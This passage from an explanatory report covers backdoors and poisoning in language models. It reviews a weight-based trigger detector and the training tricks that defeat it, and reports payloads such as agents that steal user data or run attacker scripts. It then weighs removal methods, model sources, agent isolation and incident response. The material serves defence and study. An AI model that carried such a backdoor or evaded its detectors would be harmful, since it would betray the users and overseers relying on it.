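Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger instead of the payload, and does so without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Call this s for a given token. Most of s reflects the original model, since even two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar also measures several clean fine-tunes of the same model and computes

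z = (s − average s in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation of s in clean fine-tunes

The token with the highest z is the suspected piece of the trigger.

The test's top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 backdoored versions of two small models, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and GPT-2-medium. A version of the test that corrects for differences in training raised no false alarms on six clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 39%. Khilar does not claim that the method works on models much larger than a billion parameters, and there is reason to doubt that it would. A different method, which classifies models from their weights, was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

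Khilar then attacked the method. When the attacker left the early layers untouched during the poisoning, the method still worked in 12 of 14 cases. When the attacker kept the poisoning out of more layers and made harmless changes to those layers instead, the method failed in all 16 cases. The most worrying attack added the detection formula to the training objective and penalised the model for a high score. The method then failed to detect either backdoor at any penalty strength, while the backdoors still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not fall.

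All these comparisons require the earlier version to be clean. If the original developer's pretraining data contained the poison, the base model and the derivative both have the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. Activation matching has an advantage because the trusted model can come from another developer.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in certain models, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two kinds of simple two-layer network that use random features. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve, but this is not a serious weakness, because modern encryption depends on similar assumptions.

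Later researchers extended the idea to pretrained image models. Others proved that, for one class of deeper networks, even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. None of these results covers a language model trained on poisoned text.

The proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights. A dishonest provider or someone who uploads a derivative could do that, but someone who posts poisoned text on the web could not, because the developer's ordinary training sets the weights. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this difference matters because poisoning works only if ordinary training can learn to recognise the trigger from examples. By this argument, a trigger that is too hard to learn can't be planted through poisoned data, and someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct a learnable one.

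If Kaneko is right, the proofs of undetectability do not apply to poisoned web text. That would leave detection possible in principle, but it would not give testers a working tool. Khilar's method found ordinary backdoors in small models, but failed against attackers who controlled the training and took steps to evade it, which someone who only posts text on the web could not do. The proofs matter most to someone who distrusts the model's builder, because a scanner that caught every known backdoor might still miss one planted by a skilled and hostile builder.

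### Removing a backdoor

A customer who kept a clean copy of the original model can return to it, but a developer with poison in its pretraining data would have to find the source and retrain from scratch. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repair a poisoned model.

Pruning deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. Hughes and colleagues pruned their backdoored models in five ways. Deleting half of the attention heads, the parts that draw on earlier tokens, cut the average success rate of backdoors meant to bypass refusal from about 21% to 10%. Deleting half of the layers that process each token separately cut it to 7%. The pruned models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test, so few users would want them.

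Pruning worked worse on the backdoors that made answers negative. Deleting half of those parts cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. Deleting 90% raised the rate to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of random guessing. This rise is hard to interpret because the model used as a judge may rate a ruined model's output as negative.

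A more precise approach is to find the backdoor inside the model and switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tried this on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that changed language after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features could suppress the change. Khilar similarly found that the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight read by the detection method was reset to its original value. Testers therefore can't assume that deleting a trace of a backdoor removes the backdoor itself.

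Further training on clean data is simpler but unreliable. It weakened some of the backdoors in earlier experiments but strengthened the one that Hu and colleagues planted in coding agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a more targeted method, latent adversarial training. The developer disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. This improved removal in the models tested, and the developer did not need to know the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. Anyone can check the stated trigger by trying it, and the developer can use it to counter the backdoor.

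### Measuring removal when the trigger is unknown

In an experiment, researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so they can measure the attack success rate with the real trigger before and after the repair. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. With ordinary prompts, the user would measure a success rate near zero both times, however many they tried.

If a scan has found a phrase that triggers the backdoor, the user can measure the success rate with that phrase. The user should also try variations not used in the repair, because the repair may have taught the model to ignore that one phrase while leaving the backdoor in place. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*, where the real trigger still worked.

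If no scan has found a working trigger phrase, the user can plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model and then apply the same repair to the copy. If the planted backdoor worked 95% of the time before the repair and 2% afterwards, that would be good evidence that the method removes backdoors of that type from that model, but weaker evidence that it removes any unknown one. Planting several types, including one triggered by a topic, would make the test more informative.

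Running the scanner again after the repair is less convincing, because a repair can remove the signal that the scanner detects and leave the backdoor working, as Khilar's attackers did on purpose. The user should also repeat the ordinary tests of the model's abilities, because a repair that damages the model enough will lower the attack success rate through that damage alone.

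## Choosing a source and limiting the remaining risk

No scan or repair can show that a model is clean, so some risk remains whichever source a customer chooses. The customer therefore has to limit what a bad model could do. The table compares five options, assuming that the customer vets the companies involved and checks every download.

| | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model from a vetted host | Developer's weights run in-house | Third-party derivative run in-house | Open-data model run in-house |
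|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have poisoned it | The developer, its suppliers, anyone on the web | The same, plus the host | The developer, its suppliers, anyone on the web | The same, plus everyone who modified it | The developer, its suppliers, anyone on the web |
| What the customer can inspect | Answers | Answers, and the original weights | Weights | Weights, and sometimes the added data | Weights, data and training code |
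| How to correct a fault | Wait for the provider, which can fix it for everyone | Change model or host | Go back a version or retrain | Go back to the original model | Find the source, then retrain or change model |
| Who receives the customer's data | The provider | The host | Nobody, unless an agent sends it out | Nobody, unless an agent sends it out | Nobody, unless an agent sends it out |
| Dependence on one supplier | High | Low if other hosts offer the model | Low after the download | Low, but there may be no updates | Low after the download |
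| Cost | High price, little staff time | Often a much lower price | Hardware and staff | Hardware and staff, but less fine-tuning | Hardware and staff |
| Capability | Highest | A few months behind | Lower on modest hardware | Varies, sometimes good in one field | Usually below the best open-weight models |

There are few open-data models to choose from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full data recipe. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Olmo and Marin among the exceptions and places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their data.

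### The capability gap in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest closed leader scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a customer who rules out Chinese models falls almost three months further behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

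The gap is larger in some kinds of work. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points in a test of professional knowledge work. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a 92-point lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as the benchmarks suggest. It also warns that benchmarks could overstate the gap, since some companies that host open models may serve degraded copies.

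Most of these comparisons use models running on large hosted systems. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that a customer with less hardware gives up more performance. In Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model of any size was three points below the leading closed model on one index, the best that fits on one server was 10 points below, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points below. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips.

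### Price and dependence

Hosted open-weight models can cost much less than closed ones. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. A customer that runs a model in-house has to handle legal compliance as well as security, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 51% of those who used open models had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, attributes the gap more to missing tools than to weak models.

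Customers can also lose access to a closed model without warning. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) recounts an example from Mozilla's chief technology officer. On June 12, 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The UK's AI Security Institute lists protection from such shutdowns as a benefit of open weights, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Customers who prefer a closed model can get some of this protection by keeping a second model tested and ready.

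### A small firm that drafts text

Suppose ten employees at a marketing firm each ask a chatbot for 20 drafts a day, and a person reads every draft before it leaves the firm. Poisoning would most likely appear as a slanted or false claim that the model learned from the web. A backdoor with a rare trigger is a minor concern, because the model can't run commands or send anything.

The firm should use a hosted closed model through a business account, because it has nobody to maintain a server and the price difference is small. At 200 drafts a day and 1,000 tokens per draft, the firm would generate 50 million tokens over 250 working days. At the list prices above, that would cost $2,500 a year with Claude Fable 5 and $220 with GLM-5.2, excluding the smaller charge for input. A few days of an employee's time would cost more than the difference.

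The employees still have to check facts against a source outside the chatbot, and they should be more careful when a draft compares rival products. If the firm generated a hundred times as much text, an open-weight model from a vetted host would become the better choice, provided this cheaper model did as well on the firm's own drafts. The staff could not read everything at that volume, and if the firm published drafts unread, it would need to test regularly for slants, whichever model it used.

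### A hospital that fine-tunes on its own records

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patient records, but its rules forbid sending the records outside, so it can't use either hosted option. The most likely source of poison is then something the hospital adds itself, either bad examples in its fine-tuning data or a model that someone else has already fine-tuned for medicine.

Using a medical derivative saves a hospital the work of fine-tuning, but the derivative may contain a backdoor. One of the backdoored assistants that Zhang and Pei built was for people who care for Alzheimer's patients. In tests with simulated data, it stole user details in response to more than 94% of the questions that contained the trigger. Across all their models, triggers of two or more words set off the backdoor in at most 0.3% of ordinary queries, and scores on a general test fell by less than 1%. A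 hospital that tested such a model with a few hundred ordinary questions would therefore probably not notice the backdoor.

The hospital should instead download the developer's own weights, run them on a server with no internet connection and fine-tune them on records that its staff have checked. This removes one unknown supplier and keeps the model from sending records out. The hospital must also keep the fine-tuned model away from the public, because a dishonest publisher of the original weights could try to extract patient records through it. None of this prevents a wrong summary, so a clinician still has to check important details against the record.

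The hospital could start from an American model instead of a Chinese one. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes American models that companies can run on their own servers, and reports that the accounting firm EY is already tuning Nvidia's for financial documents. An open-data model would be even better if it did well enough on the hospital's own cases. Ettinger and colleagues released one such model, Olmo 3, with tools for tracing its output back to the training data, which would help staff investigate a strange medical claim.

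The decision could change if the rules allowed an outside company to process records under contract, since a hosted closed model might be safer than a badly maintained server. Mozilla notes that closed services usually come with security audits, terms for US health privacy law and an option to retain no data. A medical derivative could also become acceptable if its makers published their data and independent clinicians tested it. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) mentions a possible candidate, an open medical model that researchers in Lausanne built with the Red Cross. The model's clinical trials were still in preparation in September.

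### A software company with a coding agent

Suppose a software company wants to give a coding agent shell access, which lets the agent run commands on a computer. The company adds no training data, so the most likely source of a backdoor is web text in the developer's pretraining data. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted shows the possible harm. They used another model to check the commands that this trigger produced, and it classified 98.5% as commands that would have downloaded and run the attacker's script. The attacker can replace the script at any time, and so could use the same backdoor to steal passwords and later to delete files.

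Prompt injection is probably a more common danger, and an agent can also delete something by mistake. The company can include all three in a rough estimate:

expected yearly cost = price + lost time + isolation + (b + h) × s × damage

Here b is the yearly chance that a backdoor leads to a harmful command, h is the yearly chance that prompt injection or a mistake does, and s is the chance that such a command causes serious damage. All figures in the next table are illustrative assumptions.

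| Assumption | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model from a vetted host |
|---|---|---|
| Price per year | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Engineers' time lost to a weaker model | $0 | $150,000 |
| b, harmful command from a backdoor | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| h, harmful command from injection or a mistake | 4% | 6% |

Serious damage costs an assumed $5 million. The company assumes that s is 50% if the agent runs on an engineer's own computer. On an isolated machine, which costs $30,000 a year, it assumes that s is 5%. For the closed model on an isolated machine, the sum is

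$200,000 + $0 + $30,000 + (0.001 + 0.04) × 0.05 × $5,000,000 = $240,250

| Expected yearly cost | Engineer's own computer | Isolated machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | $302,500 | $240,250 |
| Open-weight model from a vetted host | $385,000 | $275,500 |

On these assumptions, the company should choose the closed model and run it on an isolated machine. The $150,000 of lost time is the assumption most likely to reverse the choice of model. The open-weight model would be cheaper overall if its weaker performance cost less than about $115,000 in engineers' time. The company can measure the lost time by having engineers try both models for a month.

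The chance of a backdoor is the hardest figure to estimate, but it barely affects the choice. The closed model's chance would have to rise from 0.1% to more than 14% before the open-weight model became cheaper. Most of the benefit of isolation also comes from stopping prompt injection and mistakes. If isolation stopped only backdoors, it would save just $2,250 a year, and it would pay for itself only if the chance of a backdoor were above about 1.3%.

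However, an average can hide a ruinous loss. If losing $5 million would bankrupt the company, it should isolate the agent even when the sum comes out slightly against doing so. The price could also be much higher, since coding agents use a lot of tokens. According to @IT, Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. If customers' contracts forbade sending code to a third party, the company would have to run an open-weight model itself.

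### Limiting what a bad model can do

Hu and colleagues think controlling an agent's actions is more practical than guaranteeing clean training data. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to run a command before it can do damage. Filtering the input would not work well against a trigger like a file path, because the agent needs real paths to do its job. Zhang and Pei also recommend limiting what an agent can do, but neither group tested such limits, so the case for them rests mainly on how the attacks work.

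The first limit is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. A coding agent might get a password that works for one project and expires after an hour. Zhang and Pei suggest that an agent that can read private data should need separate permission to send anything out. They would also restrict outgoing requests to approved addresses, cap their volume and flag long strings of unreadable text. Data can still leak if an approved address belongs to a site where anyone can receive messages or publish files.

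These controls have to cover outgoing requests as well as incoming text. Zhang and Pei tested two security filters and seven programs that rank search results, and none stopped the theft of data. All nine inspect the text that a search returns, but the stolen data leaves in the request.

With isolated execution, the agent works on a temporary machine that contains no customer data or valuable passwords and cannot reach the company's other systems. If the machine also has no general internet access, a command that downloads a script fails. The set-up needs its own test, because a single fault in Irregular's environment let AI models reach real systems.

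Some actions, such as paying money, deleting a database or running downloaded code, should wait for a person's approval. These requests should be rare, because people tire of approving things. Mozilla reports that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time, though most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not show how often people approve a dangerous one. The person should see the exact command, since a backdoored model could write a misleading summary of it.

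Isolation does not cover the code the agent writes, because the company later runs that code elsewhere. A reviewer therefore has to read every changed line, including lines unrelated to the request, like the one Mada's models added to their bug fixes. A second reviewer should check new network connections, changes to login checks and new outside libraries.

### A second model, and why it may share the flaw

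A second model can check the first model's commands or answers before anyone acts on them. This helps most when the two come from different developers, because a backdoor in one developer's post-training data is unlikely to be in another's.

Web text offers less protection, because competing developers may both train on Common Crawl. The number of planted pages needed for a simple backdoor depends little on corpus size, so a set large enough to affect one model may also affect the other. Developers can also share contractors or train on text generated by the same older model. This is an inference from how developers gather data, and it does not show how often two models share a backdoor.

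Two models are more likely to contain the same backdoor if the same web pages can poison both. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of containing a certain backdoor. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both contain it is 0.01%. If half of each model's risk comes from web pages that affect both, the chance is about 0.5%, or 50 times higher.

A customer can reduce the overlap by choosing a checker from another developer that trained on different sources, or an older model that predates the suspected text. Showing the checker only the proposed command, without the conversation that led to it, may also help, because the trigger may be in the conversation. But the checker then has less context for judging whether the command makes sense. For a few clear dangers, a fixed rule, such as blocking every download from an unapproved address, is better than a second model because it has no training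 data to poison.

### Responding to a suspected poisoning

Suppose the coding agent tries to download a script from an address nobody recognises. If the agent could still do harm, someone should immediately cut off its access, which takes minutes, without deleting anything. The company can then work through six steps.

1. **Preserve the version and inputs.** Save the model's exact version, its settings, the whole conversation, the hidden instructions, and every file and web page that the agent read. For an in-house model, also save the weights, adapters and chat template. For a hosted model, ask the provider to keep that version and its logs. Save the script as well, because the attacker may later replace it with a harmless one.

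2. **Reproduce the behaviour.** Run the saved inputs on an isolated machine with fake passwords, and repeat them many times. If a trigger works in 1.8% of independent attempts, a tester needs about 165 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the payload once. Then remove parts of the input one at a time to find what sets it off. If a web page contains instructions to run the command, and an unrelated model obeys them too, prompt injection is the likelier explanation. If the behaviour depends on a file path or a meaningless string and appears in only one model, a backdoor is more likely.

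3. **Withdraw the model.** Stop every use of that version, including uses in other departments. Replace any passwords it could have read and block the suspicious address. Don't wait for proof if the agent has access to anything important, since a false alarm costs a few days of work.

4. **Notify the supplier.** Send the saved evidence through a private channel, because publishing a working trigger would help others use it. If the model is a derivative, tell both its maker and the site that hosts it. If personal data may have leaked, get legal advice at once, since the deadline for telling the authorities may be short.

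5. **Return to an earlier version.** Test that version with the same inputs first. If the poison came from fine-tuning, the original model should be free of it. If it came from pretraining, earlier models from the same developer may have the same backdoor, and the company may have to switch to another developer.

6. **Review past outputs.** Search the logs for the trigger, the address and similar commands, going back to the first day the company used that version. Check the machines where the agent ran, and have someone reread the code it wrote. With a slanted model there may be no fixed phrase to search for. The reviewers then have to start with the outputs that could have done the most harm, such as medical summaries that a doctor acted on. This is possible only if the company has kept its logs for as long as it has relied on the outputs.
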